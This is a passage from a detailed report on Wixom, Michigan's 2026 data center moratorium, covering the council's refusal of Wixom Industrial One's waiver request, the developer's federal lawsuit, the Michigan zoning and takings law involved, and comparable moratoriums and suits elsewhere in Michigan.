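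The developer's actual site is surrounded by M-1 land, so the adjacency ban should not exclude it. Brown estimated that the site was about 2,000 feet from nearby residences, yet Passalacqua had found that a 1,000-foot setback would rule out the whole site. This is probably because the setback also runs from residential land with no homes on it yet. Griffin had mentioned a condominium site between Pontiac Trail and Gibson where construction had not begun. The 500-foot setback seems to have left the developer room to build, since on June 1 he offered to move back to 750 feet in exchange for permission to build higher.

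### The hearing on June 29

The commissioners had planned the hearing for July 20 but held it at a special meeting on June 29. They then passed several motions amending the draft and recommended it to the council, which was reviewing it in August, according to WXYZ's *Wixom City Council takes steps to regulate data centers*. The city's summary of the meeting does not list the amendments.

One of them probably removed the IRO district. In the hearing agenda, the City of Wixom's *Special Planning Commission Meeting* (2026), the ordinance's title covered IRO and OS-1 as well as M-1 and M-2. On the council's July 14 agenda, the title covered only M-1 and M-2 (City of Wixom). Staff had used the longer title for both hearings, and the new version also left out the section containing the IRO standards, though staff may have merely shortened the title.

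Dornan had argued since March that the city should save its IRO land for prominent businesses, especially near the expressway. He also said data centers employ few people once construction ends. Day thought data centers suited a district meant for industry and research, and Benson pointed out that IRO parcels tended to be larger and farther from homes. If noise was the main concern, that made IRO some of the better land for a data center. Dropping IRO would also weaken Passalacqua's April argument that the rules weren't exclusionary because they left a meaningful amount of land available in all three districts.

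The change would not affect Griffin's M-1 site, but it could leave a gap in the IRO district. If the council amended only the industrial chapter, the office chapter would still list "data processing and computer centers" as a permitted use in IRO, with no separate entry for data centers. An owner of IRO land could then claim a right to build a data center without special land use approval. The city could answer that it had defined data centers as a separate use and listed them only in M-1 and M-2.

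## July 2026: the developer's request and the council's vote

On July 14 the city council had to deal with both the data center rules the planning commission had recommended two weeks earlier and a request from Wixom Industrial One to have its own project reviewed without waiting for those rules.

### The site and the companies behind it

Dennis Griffin, a developer from the Detroit suburb of Pleasant Ridge, operates Wixom Industrial One. He told the planning commission in April that the company owned about 40 acres of former UPS land on Wixom Road and had bought another 15 acres in 2025 from Acromag, a neighboring business. The site totals 55 acres according to the City of Wixom minutes and 54 according to Rajkovic. It is wooded and lies between two businesses.

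On June 1, Griffin described the site's surroundings to the commissioners to show how industrial the area was. According to City of Wixom minutes, he said a truck parking business was 100 feet to the south, the company AFC Holcroft was 200 feet to the north, and a road, Pontiac Trail, was 500 feet away.

About 10 of the company's acres were zoned residential until 2025. Griffin sought a change to M-1 that May, and Commissioner Dornan later recalled that the plan was for an industrial park. An ordinary rezoning doesn't hold the owner to the project it planned, so the company could propose something else later.

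Griffin may already have been thinking about a data center. LoopNet's *Wixom Rd Data Center* (2025), a property listing that went on the market on March 18, 2025, advertised a proposed 400,000-square-foot data center at MidWinds Industrial Park. Data Center Map's *30625 Wixom Road*, an industry directory entry, calls Griffin's site Midwinds Industrial. Someone could have revised the listing later, so its date isn't firm proof of what the company planned that spring.

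If the date is right, it fits poorly with Griffin's statement in February 2026 that someone had recently suggested a data center. But it would help the company's case, because the land would have been marketed for a data center eight months before the council first asked for new rules, when the company had only the existing code to rely on.

Griffin's partner, Sansone Group, is a commercial real estate firm from St. Louis, Missouri, that manages, sells and develops many kinds of property. According to the directory Data Center Map, the firm has experience buying data centers. *Sansone*, a page in the Baxtel directory, lists none that the firm currently operates.

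The two companies proposed three buildings with a total of 519,400 square feet, or about 12 acres, of floor space. Even if they were single-story, the buildings would cover only a little over a fifth of the site. Data Center Map describes each building as larger than 200,000 square feet, which would bring the total to more than 600,000. Griffin told the commissioners in April that his partners had responded to feedback by moving the generators, turning the buildings and keeping 8 to 10 acres of wetlands and green space. Baxtel gives 2028 as the planned date, with expansions through 2030.

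### Power, water, tenant and cost

The companies had not published the project's power demand. Both directories list the site as near DTE's high-voltage lines, with natural gas available, but neither lists a use for the gas. In April Griffin said that DTE had confirmed it could supply enough power. By June he said the company had an agreement with the utility and would share it "when the time is right", according to City of Wixom minutes.

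The only power figure comes from the 2025 listing, in which the property's marketers claimed a commitment from DTE for 100 megawatts immediately and a plan for substantially more. One hundred megawatts would be nearly four times the power of the data center proposed in Allen Park and a tenth of the one that Google and DTE announced. The figure may be unreliable because it is a sales claim about what the site could draw, and DTE has not confirmed it. The later design is also about 30% larger than the building in the listing, so its demand could differ.

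There was no public estimate of water use either. The company planned closed-loop cooling, and Griffin promised in June that it would "not abuse water". Closed-loop systems use much less water than those that cool by evaporation, but Griffin's promise included no limit that the city could measure a project against.

The companies also had not named a tenant or given a cost. A real estate developer often builds a data center for another company to run, and that tenant's equipment largely determines how much power and cooling the buildings need. If Griffin and Sansone had no tenant yet, they may not have known the final figures.

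These gaps help explain why the company and the council could both think they were being reasonable. Griffin wanted a review because he would present the details there, but the council was deciding without those details whether an exception was safe.

### What the company asked for

In the City of Wixom agenda, staff wrote that the waiver was to "Permit the Review of a Site Plan Application for a Proposed Data Center" and listed one address and one parcel number. Griffin had been asking for much the same thing since April, when he told the commissioners that he wanted the city to judge his project on its own merits and that the moratorium was hurting his business.

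The request mattered even with only ten weeks of the moratorium left because it affected which rules would apply. A review under the existing code would let the company rely on its claim to a permitted use in M-1 and avoid the special land use approval and noise limits in the draft ordinance.

If the council had approved the request on July 14 and the company had applied immediately, the commissioners could have voted by late August at the city's usual pace, quite possibly before the new rules existed.

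A waiver would not have guaranteed that result. City staff could have decided that the existing code didn't allow data centers at all and recommended that the commissioners reject the plan. The company would then have had to appeal, but it would at least have had a decision on what the code meant, which the council had avoided giving in March.

### The evening of July 14

The meeting began at 7 p.m., and the city had prepared two overflow rooms. Steven Brown, the city manager, had told WXYZ that residents could comment on the ordinance and that he expected the first draft to cover noise, distance from homes, water and electricity.

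Residents could speak twice, for up to five minutes each time. The first comment period came early in the meeting and was limited to agenda items. The second came after the council had finished its new business. In between, the council had a few routine matters, including a truck purchase and an agreement with the school district over a new elementary school. Staff had scheduled the first reading of the data center ordinance after those, followed immediately by the waiver request.

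That order made sense because the members could look at the proposed rules before deciding whether one company should go ahead without them. But the council postponed its vote on the rules, Planet Detroit reported. It therefore voted on the waiver request with the ordinance still unfinished.

#### A Tesla and a Mack truck

The developer's side argued that the city was treating data centers unfairly. Griffin had made that argument in June, pointing out that no other business in Wixom faced a penalty for tonal noise. He compared the draft to the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The city has a reason to treat data centers differently, since their cooling equipment runs all night and most factories have quieter hours. That justifies a strict night limit better than a rule on humming only for data centers, because a factory's hum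 would bother the neighbors too.

At the July meeting, the developer also tried to distinguish his project from a data center in Dowagiac, a small city in southwestern Michigan. Dornan had told the planning commission in June about a class action lawsuit there. The developer called the Dowagiac facility an outdated "Mack truck" and his own project a "Tesla". When people pressed him for an example of a data center like the one he proposed, he gave none, according to WHMI.

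The developer named no working data center that used the technology, which weakened the presentation. The council had only the developer's word that the technology was better. If the developer had named one, the city could have asked its noise engineer to check measurements taken there, or called officials in that community. Gottschall had asked for that kind of feedback in March.

The comparison was also hard to square with what Griffin had told the commissioners six weeks earlier, that the draft noise limits could probably never be met. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a modern design could be far quieter than the one in Dowagiac and still exceed a night limit of 35 decibels for tonal sound. But promising a quiet data center weakens a developer's objection that the limits are too strict. In June, Griffin had more specifically suggested reducing the hum with variable-speed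 fan drives and different types of fans, which an engineer could evaluate.

#### The motion and the count

After about four hours of discussion, Councilmember Peter Behrmann moved to deny the request. He said the moratorium had only two months left and asked the developer to "let us finish our ordinance". He then said he would "modify" his motion to base the denial on "the reasonableness of the health and safety for the residents and city", grounds that appear to match the waiver clause. The council passed the modified motion unanimously at around 11:30 p.m.

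The vote was probably 6–0, but neither WHMI nor Planet Detroit gave a count. The council has seven voting members, including the mayor, and the agenda listed T. Gronlund-Fox as excused. Staff prepare the agenda before the meeting, so it doesn't prove who attended.

#### What residents said

Nearly all of the residents whom reporters quoted opposed the project. Abigail Saliba told WXYZ before the meeting that the project was a waste of money, water and resources. David Pierce wanted data centers built in states with more space, such as Arizona and New Mexico, although hot, dry places have their own problems with cooling and water.

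Steve Murphy, who comes from Saline Township, was worried about water, electricity and how few people work at data centers once they open. He also objected to tax breaks, probably thinking of the one Saline Township's board was then considering for Oracle. He thought AI had made life a little easier but would eliminate millions of jobs in the long run, and he wanted companies to slow down. WXYZ found one resident who supported the project because it might create jobs, but that person did not want to appear on camera.

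After the vote, several residents thanked the council. One man suggested extending the moratorium "while you still can" so the city could get the rules right. A woman complained that the developer had shamed residents for wanting a good community, and another speaker was grateful for the emotion in the crowd.

There is no sign that a large group in Wixom wanted the data center but stayed home, though people who stay at a council meeting until almost midnight are not a fair sample of a city of 17,000. Planet Detroit cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 14% of Americans supported a data center in their own community.

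Most of these objections were to data centers in general, and the council could not have settled them by approving or refusing one review. Water use and noise are relevant to a waiver because the clause refers to health, safety and welfare, but AI's effect on national employment is not. A council that refused a site plan for that reason would have trouble defending its decision in court. Behrmann's motion was limited to health, safety and timing.

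### Whether the refusal fits the waiver clause

Behrmann gave more of a reason for the refusal than the City of Wixom moratorium resolution required, but it wasn't very clear because he conflated the resolution's separate conditions for safety and reasonableness. Planet Detroit explained more clearly that the council considered the request unreasonable given concerns about health, safety and welfare.

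Behrmann did not identify a specific danger from the project in the remarks WHMI quoted. Baxtel's entry lists heavy electrical load and noise among the council's concerns, though it is a short secondhand description. It is more natural to read the motion as a judgment that reviewing a data center would be unwise before the city had rules for keeping data centers safe than as a conclusion that this one would be unsafe.

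The evidence on safety was mixed and mostly general. Darren Brown, Griffin's acoustics engineer, had told the planning commission in April that the project was feasible and that its distance from homes made the site favorable. He also said it would present challenges, and his support depended on the city adopting "reasonable and balanced" standards, according to City of Wixom minutes. His opinion therefore partly supported each side, since the council wanted standards in place first.

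On the other side, Councilmember J. Kennedy had said in April that data centers can meet decibel limits and still produce infrasound, sound too low-pitched for people to hear. He said it could make houses vibrate a mile away and cause anxiety and nausea. The City of Wixom minutes record no source for this, and nobody had studied whether Griffin's project would produce enough infrasound to have these effects. His claim was a reason to ask for a study, but a much weaker reason to conclude that the project was dangerous.

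#### How much the remaining two months mattered

Behrmann's strongest argument was about timing. The planning commission had finished its work, and waiting another ten weeks is a modest burden for one company whose buildings would not open before 2028. Refusing a waiver would have been harder to justify in April, when almost all of the six-month moratorium remained.

A weakness of this argument is that it treats the company's loss as a delay, when the company was mainly worried about what would come after the delay. From the city's point of view, the purpose of the moratorium was to apply the new rules to projects like this one. Landowners generally have no right to expect zoning to stay the same, and if the city had let the largest known project through just before finishing its rules, it would have had little left to regulate.

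The two months were also not certain, since the council could extend the moratorium. The council used up some of the time Behrmann was relying on when it postponed its vote on the rules.

#### The developer's best reply

The developer could reply that if unfinished rules are enough reason to refuse a waiver, nobody can ever get one, because a moratorium lasts only while the rules are unfinished. The waiver clause would then have no purpose. To give it some effect, the council would have to consider the particular project, which is on land surrounded by industry, and explain why reviewing it would do harm.

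This argument is good but goes a little too far, because the clause could still help an owner whose project had little to do with the reasons for the moratorium, such as a manufacturer adding a server room, or someone who would suffer serious hardship from waiting. Griffin's project was the kind of large data center that the council had wanted rules for since November. According to WXYZ, the company later said it had spent tens of thousands of dollars on its proposals, a small sum for a development of this size. The council could reasonably decide that a large data center should be the last kind of project to get an exception.

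As a compromise, the council could also have offered to let staff begin reviewing the plan on the condition that the project follow whatever rules the city adopted. The clause doesn't mention conditions, so a lawyer might have questioned the arrangement, but it would have addressed the fear that the company was trying to get its project approved under the old code. It would also have tested Griffin's claim that he only wanted a hearing on the merits. Neither WHMI nor Planet Detroit reported such an offer from either side.

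The developer could also object that Behrmann, who moved the denial, had made up his mind three months before hearing the presentation, and for a reason that Griffin's engineer disputed. At the council meeting on April 14, Behrmann responded to an email about data centers by assuring residents that he would not approve one "around Pontiac Trail or north of Pontiac Trail", because that was too close to existing homes. Griffin's site is 500 feet from that road.

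The objection would be more serious if the council had been deciding on the site plan, where the law limits officials to written standards. Council members make policy, and voters expect them to have views on where large projects should go. The promise was also vague, since it is unclear whether "around" Pontiac Trail includes land 500 feet away. Behrmann was only one of the members who voted, and in March he was also the one who insisted that the city was not prohibiting data centers. Still, his April remark makes it harder to accept that timing was his only reason in July.

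### What the vote left unchanged

The council voted without ruling on the merits of Griffin's site plan. No city body had reviewed the plan, so there was still no official finding on its noise, water use or layout. Griffin could still seek approval once the moratorium ended. Baxtel nevertheless marked the project "in doubt", while Data Center Map continued to list it as planned.

The vote also did not ban data centers from Wixom or extend the moratorium. Whether the draft rules would allow this data center in practice depended mostly on the noise limits, which the council had not yet voted on. The council next took up the rules on August 11, four weeks into the remaining ten.

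## August to December 2026: the lawsuit, the new rules and the end of the moratorium

Wixom Industrial One sued the city on August 7, 2026, about three weeks after the council refused the waiver and four days before the council took up the data center rules again. As of August 25, the last date in the known record of the dispute, the city was considering finishing the rules and ending the moratorium early, and the suit had no known ruling.

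### What the developer alleges

The company sued the city in the U.S. District Court in Detroit, accusing it of violating the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, according to Rajkovic, who drew on a report in Crain's Detroit. The company says its land was already zoned for a data center and that the city created the moratorium after public sentiment changed. It also says the city used the company's rough site plan to write rules restrictive enough to rule out any data center, and that the council cared more about public opinion than about following the law.

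WXYZ reported that the company wants the court to lift the moratorium and force the project to move forward. If the court lifted the moratorium, the company could file its site plan and wait for the planning commission's decision, much as it had asked to do in July. Ordering the project to go ahead would bypass the commission, and a judge would be reluctant to do that for a plan no city body had examined. A court that finds fault with a zoning decision more often sends it back to the city.

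A violation of state zoning law isn't usually enough to bring a dispute between Michigan parties into federal court, so the company probably also made a claim under the U.S. Constitution, such as one for a denial of due process or a taking of its property. Neither Rajkovic nor WXYZ mentions such a claim. A developer who wins one can recover damages and attorney's fees from the city. The judge could decide the state claim in the same case, but could decline to if it depended on an unsettled question of Michigan law, and the company would then have to take that claim to a state court.

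#### Public opinion and the rough site plan

The company's claim about public opinion fits the July vote better than the March one. Nobody spoke about data centers before the council adopted the moratorium in March, but residents stayed until almost midnight in July to see it refuse the waiver. Either way, the claim does little to help the company's case, because council members are allowed to listen to voters when they make policy, and they had no site plan to judge.

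The allegation about the site plan is more serious, but the order of events counts against it. The city's planner presented his first draft in January, before Griffin first spoke to the planning commission. That draft's 1,000-foot setback would have excluded Griffin's entire site. The commissioners later settled on 500 feet, which seems to have left him room to build. If they had been trying to stop his project, they could have kept the 1,000 feet.

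The noise limits are better evidence for the company, because the commissioners chose the stricter of two options in June, after Griffin had described his layout to them. But the city's noise engineer, from the firm Soundscape, had offered both options as general limits and compared them with other cities' rules. Griffin also seemed happy with the process at the time. According to City of Wixom minutes, he told the commissioners on June 1 that he appreciated "being on the same team" and that Soundscape was great. He could fairly answer that he was being polite to people whose votes he needed, and that he objected to the limits the same evening.

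Planners can also properly test a draft against a real plan. They might learn that a wall needs to be higher, or that generators can go on the far side of a building. The company would have a much better case if it could show that someone chose a numerical requirement because this plan would fail it. No public document shows that, though a lawsuit would let the company's lawyers ask for the city's emails.

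Whether any data center could meet the limits is mostly an engineering question. The assumed machine from the earlier illustration, which produces 75 dBA at 50 feet, would produce about 43 dBA at 2,000 feet, the estimated distance from Griffin's site to nearby homes. That is just under the night limit of 45 dBA. Ten such machines would produce 53 dBA and a hundred would produce 63, so a large data center with a hundred machines would have to cut its noise by 18 dB, or by 28 dB if the sound was tonal. A developer might manage 18 dB with quieter fans and barriers. If it needed to cut 28 dB, it would probably have to get rid of the hum, which is expensive. Expense alone would not make compliance impossible, so the company would need an expert to show that no design could meet the limits.

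### The ordinance and the moratorium after August 11

The rules the company opposed were not yet law. On August 11 the council began reviewing the planning commission's draft, which WXYZ called the council's first step toward changing the zoning ordinance. Many people at the meeting were pleased. One speaker said the council's work put them at ease because it considered the surrounding communities as well as Wixom, and said they hoped other places would copy it.

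The moratorium had 44 days left, until September 24, though WXYZ reported that it had one month. If the council kept to its usual second and fourth Tuesdays, it would hold three more regular meetings in that time, on August 25, September 8 and September 22.

Under state law, a zoning change takes effect no sooner than seven days after the city publishes it. Rules adopted on September 22 would therefore have taken effect around the end of the month at the earliest, several days after the moratorium was due to end. To have the rules in force by September 24 without a special meeting, the council needed to adopt them by September 8.

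A short gap between the moratorium and the new rules would have been less risky for the city than it sounds. The company could have filed its site plan on September 25, but the city's review takes four to six weeks, and the new rules would have taken effect before the review ended. Michigan courts generally apply the zoning in force when they decide a case, not when the developer applied. The Court of Appeals described that rule in *Landon Holdings v. Grattan Township* (2003), with two exceptions: when the developer already has a vested right, and when the city changed its ordinance in bad faith and with unjustified delay. Wixom had been working on its rules since November 2025, nine months before the suit, so it would be hard to argue that the city created them to defend against it.

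On August 25, Planet Detroit, citing the news site MLive, reported that the city was considering finalizing its rules and ending the moratorium early, which could resolve the lawsuit. Under the resolution, the moratorium ended by September 24 unless the council voted to extend it. It is unclear whether the council ended it early, whether it adopted, amended or rejected the draft rules, and whether the company dropped its suit or applied for approval.

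Ending the moratorium would resolve only part of the dispute. A judge would have no reason to lift a moratorium that no longer existed, but the company could still seek damages for the months it lost if it had a valid constitutional claim. If the council adopted the June noise limits unchanged, the company could apply but would face limits it says no data center can meet. It could then amend its complaint to challenge the adopted ordinance. Ending the moratorium early would be more likely to settle the dispute if the council also softened the penalty for tonal sound, or if the company decided it could comply.

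### Whether a resolution can pause a zoning ordinance

The company's best legal argument may be that Wixom's council imposed the moratorium by resolution. Courts usually require a council to change or suspend an ordinance by adopting another ordinance, which involves a hearing and readings.

The city answers that its six-month pause changed nothing permanently. Courts generally treat an ordinance as a lasting rule and a resolution as a way to decide something particular or temporary. The Michigan Constitution also requires courts to read cities' powers generously. But the company can reply that the council still suspended a landowner's right, even if only for six months.

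The Zoning Enabling Act does not settle the matter. Section 404 lets a community adopt a temporary zoning ordinance while it prepares its first permanent one. The temporary ordinance lasts one year, with up to two years of renewals. Wixom already had zoning, so the section doesn't apply. The company could argue that legislators considered temporary controls and allowed them only by ordinance and only in communities preparing their first permanent zoning. The city could argue that a rule for places without zoning has little bearing on what a city with an existing code may do.

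The council may not have given the distinction much thought, though the evidence is slight. The minutes, in the City of Wixom's *Wixom City Council Meeting* (2026), record that Gottschall "wanted to introduce a moratorium ordinance", although his motion was for a resolution. He may have misspoken, or the person taking the minutes may have chosen the word "ordinance".

Other Michigan communities took the safer route of passing their moratoriums as ordinances. Lansing's council passed a 182-day moratorium by 7 votes to 1 on the night before Wixom refused the waiver. According to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026), council members had received a draft in April, so the process took about three months, compared with one evening in Wixom. In western Michigan, Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) put the pause in its own numbered article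 and included a finding that Michigan courts recognize moratoriums as a legitimate way "to preserve the status quo" during planning.

#### The problem of "data processing"

This claim can succeed only if the code already allowed data centers. If it didn't, the resolution suspended nothing the company was entitled to, and its form hardly matters. The company therefore has to persuade the court that a data center counts as "data processing and other computer-related services", the disputed phrase in the M-1 table.

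The City of Wixom may have helped the company on this point when it summarized the draft rules for residents. It described the new definition of a data center as covering "large scale data processing", along with servers, storage and related equipment. The company can argue that large-scale data processing is still data processing. The city can answer that it was using everyday language to explain a new category, which it needed because of the scale. The company's argument is stronger, but it relies on a web page, and a judge would give more weight to the code.

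The company might gain little even if it won the lawsuit. Striking down the resolution would restore the old code, but the city could apply its new rules as soon as they took effect. To get more than that, the company would have to show that it would have gained approval and started building during the months the city wrongly blocked it.

### Vested rights

A landowner with a vested right can finish a project under the old rules even after the city changes them. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a permit was not enough to create this right and that the owner also had to have begun real construction. Preliminary work, such as ordering plans and surveying the land, did not count. The Michigan Court of Appeals applied the same approach in *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984), holding that owners without a building permit generally have no vested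 right, even if they have spent a lot of money preparing to build.

Griffin's company had no permit and no construction under way, and it had not filed a site plan when the council adopted the moratorium. Michigan courts disregard preliminary costs like its spending on proposals. Its land purchases don't help its case much either, because the land can still be used for an industrial park.

The rule requires a permit and some construction because they are visible evidence that the owner relied on the city's decision. If plans alone were enough, a developer could protect itself from any new ordinance by commissioning drawings as soon as it heard that the city was considering one. The rule can still seem unfair to a company that can't get a permit because the city has stopped accepting applications. That company would do better to rely on the bad-faith exception than on a vested right, though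 the evidence of bad faith by Wixom is thin.

### Exclusionary zoning

Section 207 of Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act restricts exclusionary zoning. A city cannot completely prohibit a land use that is needed in the city or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the city has no appropriate location for it. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that many people wrongly believe a community can simply ban data centers.

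A court would probably not treat the six-month moratorium as a total prohibition, even though it barred data centers everywhere in Wixom, because the council had set an end date and was writing rules that would allow them in industrial districts. A city that kept renewing its moratorium would be in a weaker position, because the renewals would eventually amount to a ban.

The company's argument against the draft rules is harder to dismiss. Section 207 covers an ordinance that has "the effect" of a total prohibition, so the words "special land use" in the city's table would not be enough to defend the ordinance if the company proved that no data center could meet the noise limits anywhere in M-1 or M-2. The company would have to show this for the whole city, however. Limits that ruled out only Griffin's design or site would not amount to excluding the use.

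The company would also have to show a need, and it is unclear what that means for a data center. A Wixom resident may need a nearby grocery store, but can use an AI service that runs on servers in another state. The company could point to the developers competing for sites in Michigan and to any tenant willing to sign a lease. The city could respond that this shows industry demand rather than a need in the area, and that the campuses in Saline and Lyon townships meet whatever need exists. A named tenant that had to be near Detroit would help the company a great deal.

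In 2025 the developer Related Digital and local landowners sued Saline Township after its board refused to rezone 575 acres. According to Planet Detroit (2025), they called the refusal exclusionary zoning under the Michigan Constitution and defined that as a community unreasonably excluding "a legitimate land use". The case shows how a developer can plead exclusionary zoning, but not whether the claim would win, because the parties settled before a judge decided it.

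Wixom would struggle to use the exception for places with no suitable land. Michael Homier, the municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that some communities may have no appropriate site. But Wixom's planners had proposed allowing data centers in its industrial districts and had mapped the remaining land. The city is better off defending the rules as strict but achievable.

### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the government may owe money even for a temporary taking, so a developer can pursue a claim after a moratorium ends. But the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished temporary takings from the normal delays of getting permits and changing zoning.

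The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Owners who had bought lots to build houses argued that a complete ban on building is always a taking for as long as it lasts. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It reasoned that land keeps much of its value when a ban is temporary, and that automatically having to compensate owners would push officials to plan in a hurry. The Court also warned that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

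Courts instead weigh three things: how much money the owner loses, how far the rule upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and what kind of government action is involved. None of these favors Griffin's company much. Wixom's pause was less than a fifth as long as Tahoe's and stopped only data centers, so the company could still have sought approval for warehouses or the industrial park it first planned. The company says it assembled the land for that park. A general rule written to control noise is also a normal use of zoning power.

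The company would have a stronger argument about financial harm if the delay had made it lose a tenant or a commitment from DTE to supply electricity. Data center companies are in a hurry, and one that can't get a site in Wixom may lease elsewhere. But the company had not named a tenant, and the buildings were not due to open until 2028.

Wixom's council had this body of law in mind, at least generally. It stated in its resolution that any new rules should be consistent with "controlling precedent from the United States Supreme Court". The city's lawyers may have borrowed this from standard wording, and it gives the city no extra protection, unlike the moratorium's six-month limit.

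### Whether the city had made a final decision

A federal court usually won't hear a claim about how zoning applies to a particular property until the city has reached a final position, because the judge would otherwise have to guess what the city would have allowed. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), owners no longer have to seek compensation in state court first, but they still need that final position.

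The city can argue that the council only postponed a decision, since it refused a review without approving or rejecting the plan. A ruling in a similar dispute in Northville Township favors the city. In *Miles Christi Religious Order v. Township of Northville* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan dismissed a religious order's suit because the order had neither submitted a site plan nor appealed to the zoning board.

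The company has a good answer. The religious order could have submitted a plan but chose not to, whereas Wixom wouldn't accept one from the company. The Supreme Court also said in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021) that the requirement is fairly modest, and that the owner needs to show only that officials have committed to a position, not that it has followed every available procedure. In July the council committed to a position on the question the company cared about most, which was whether its plan could be reviewed under the existing code before the moratorium ended.

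The outcome probably depends on the claim. A challenge to the council's power to adopt a moratorium by resolution doesn't require a decision on any site plan. The complaint about the new rules was premature on August 7, because the council hadn't adopted them and could still change the noise limits the following week. Even after adoption, a judge might expect the company to apply for special land use approval and ask the zoning board for a variance before claiming that the rules leave it with nothing.

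### The Gibraltar suit

Ten days after Griffin's company sued, another developer, Raeden, brought a similar case against Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people on the Detroit River. Raeden wants to put a 100-megawatt data center in an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property. Its purchase of the property from Cal Realty, which joined the suit, depends on approval of the project. CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* (2026) covers the complaint, and Planet Detroit reported that the case went to Judge Robert White.

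The important difference is that Raeden applied in February 2026, before Gibraltar approved its moratorium on March 9 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*). Raeden argues that the "timing, text, and surrounding circumstances" show that officials adopted the moratorium specifically to stop review of its project. Raeden also has a clearer claim to favorable zoning, because the property's zoning permits a data center, according to a city fact sheet.

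| | Wixom | Gibraltar |
|---|---|---|
| Application before the moratorium | None | February 2026, according to the developer |
| Moratorium adopted | March 24, 2026 | March 9, 2026 |
| Length | Six months | One year |
| Did the existing code allow a data center? | Disputed | Yes, according to a city fact sheet |
| Suit filed | August 7, 2026 | August 17, 2026 |

Raeden still doesn't have a vested right under the usual Michigan rule, since an application is not a permit and it has not begun construction. Its better argument is that the city owed it a decision. A developer with a complete application for a permitted use can argue that officials had little discretion to refuse it. Griffin's company can argue this only if it wins the dispute about data processing, and it had no application on file. It had only requested a waiver, which the council "may" grant or refuse.

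The timing also makes Raeden's allegation of bad faith more believable, but doesn't prove it. Brian Connolly, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan who studies real estate, told Planet Detroit that cities naturally wait to impose a pause until a new kind of project looks likely to arrive. By his reasoning, a city that acts just after an application arrives may simply have noticed a gap in its rules. That explanation is more plausible for Wixom because its council had asked for rules three months before Griffin spoke publicly about a data center.

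Gibraltar had not responded to the complaint by August 25, and its administrator declined to comment on the litigation. Nick Manolias, a resident, told the city council that a July storm had left people without power for three or four days, and he doubted the city could supply such a large data center. The companies say in the lawsuit that the facility would generate most of its own power and affect the city far less than the steel industry did. Planet Detroit noted that Humbug Marsh, part of an international wildlife refuge, is directly across the road from the site.

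### Lawsuits as pressure

Connolly thinks moratoriums that follow the arrival of a new land use tend to hold up in court, although cities can get into trouble by extending them indefinitely. Homier and other lawyers who advise Michigan municipalities have said much the same. Their clients want to hear this, so Connolly's agreement is useful, but he was speaking about moratoriums in general and about Gibraltar, not about whether Wixom should have used an ordinance.

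If most of these suits are likely to fail, developers may have reasons other than winning to file them. Connolly suspects that Raeden wants to get Gibraltar to negotiate, because officials would then have to consider the risk of paying damages and attorney's fees. He also suggested that the suit could be a "placeholder" that Raeden would amend if the city later adopted rules the company disliked. That description fits the Wixom suit at least as well, since Griffin's company sued when the council was about to review rules the company already disliked.

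Raeden denies trying to force its way in. Its president, Jason Green, told WXYZ that the suit is meant to restart the city's review and have officials judge the application under the existing code. A spokesperson, Kenyatta Mitchell, told Planet Detroit that the company was challenging a process and not the community. In March, Green had said that he disliked litigation and the company had no reason to be in Gibraltar without community support.

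A developer benefits from a review under the existing code because that code has no special rules for data centers. A company that applied before the rules changed has a fair complaint about being made to wait. But both cities adopted their moratoriums to avoid reviewing data centers under the existing code, so a developer that won such a review would have won most of what was in dispute.

A lawsuit can end a moratorium before a court rules. In Hill County, Texas, a developer sued for $100 million over a moratorium of up to one year, and the county commissioners voted unanimously to end it two weeks after adopting it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that they replaced it with a checklist for data center developers, which the county's top official, Shane Brassell, considered legally safer. Wixom had less reason to back down, because Michigan cities have broad zoning power under state law,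 while Texas counties have very little. If Wixom did end its moratorium early by adopting new rules, it would have conceded little, because the council had planned from the start to end it that way.

Connolly said a win for the developers in Gibraltar would make municipalities hesitate to use moratoriums at all. A loss for Wixom could have a narrower effect. If a judge ruled only that the council should have used an ordinance, other cities could still pause data centers by ordinance, which takes longer.

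## How other Michigan communities fared, 2025 to 2026

At least 52 Michigan communities had enacted data center moratoriums by late June 2026, according to Michigan Public. No newer statewide count is known, but at least two more communities have since enacted them, bringing the total to at least 54. Some of the earlier moratoriums have ended. Lansing adopted a six-month moratorium in July that runs until January 25, 2027, according to the public broadcaster WKAR. In November, the trustees of Alpena Township, in northeastern Michigan, approved a one-year halt on accepting or processing applications, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

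Most data center moratoria in Michigan last six months to a year. *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), a dataset that runs to late April, has 34 entries, including a few proposals. Twelve are for about six months and ten are for a year. The shortest was 90 days, in the city of Mason, and Manchester Township adopted one of up to two years. The dataset is incomplete, since it leaves out Wixom.

Mason's council used its 90 days to create a new zoning district for technology companies. A petition by residents then suspended the ordinance, and the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it. By late April the city had neither a moratorium nor new rules.

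Some communities decided against a moratorium. Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, rejected one in May 2026, a day before Meridian Township, near Lansing, unanimously adopted one, according to Michigan Public (2026). Lowell already had a proposal from Microsoft for a site in a business park.

### Whether the land already had the right zoning

How much a community could do about a project depended largely on whether the developer needed a rezoning, because officials have much more freedom to refuse a rezoning than a site plan.

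| Community | Did the project need a rezoning? | What local officials did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township | Yes, from farmland | Refused it in September 2025 | A lawsuit, a settlement, and construction from November 2025 |
| Howell Township | Yes, from mostly farmland | Adopted a moratorium in November 2025 | The applicants withdrew in December 2025 |
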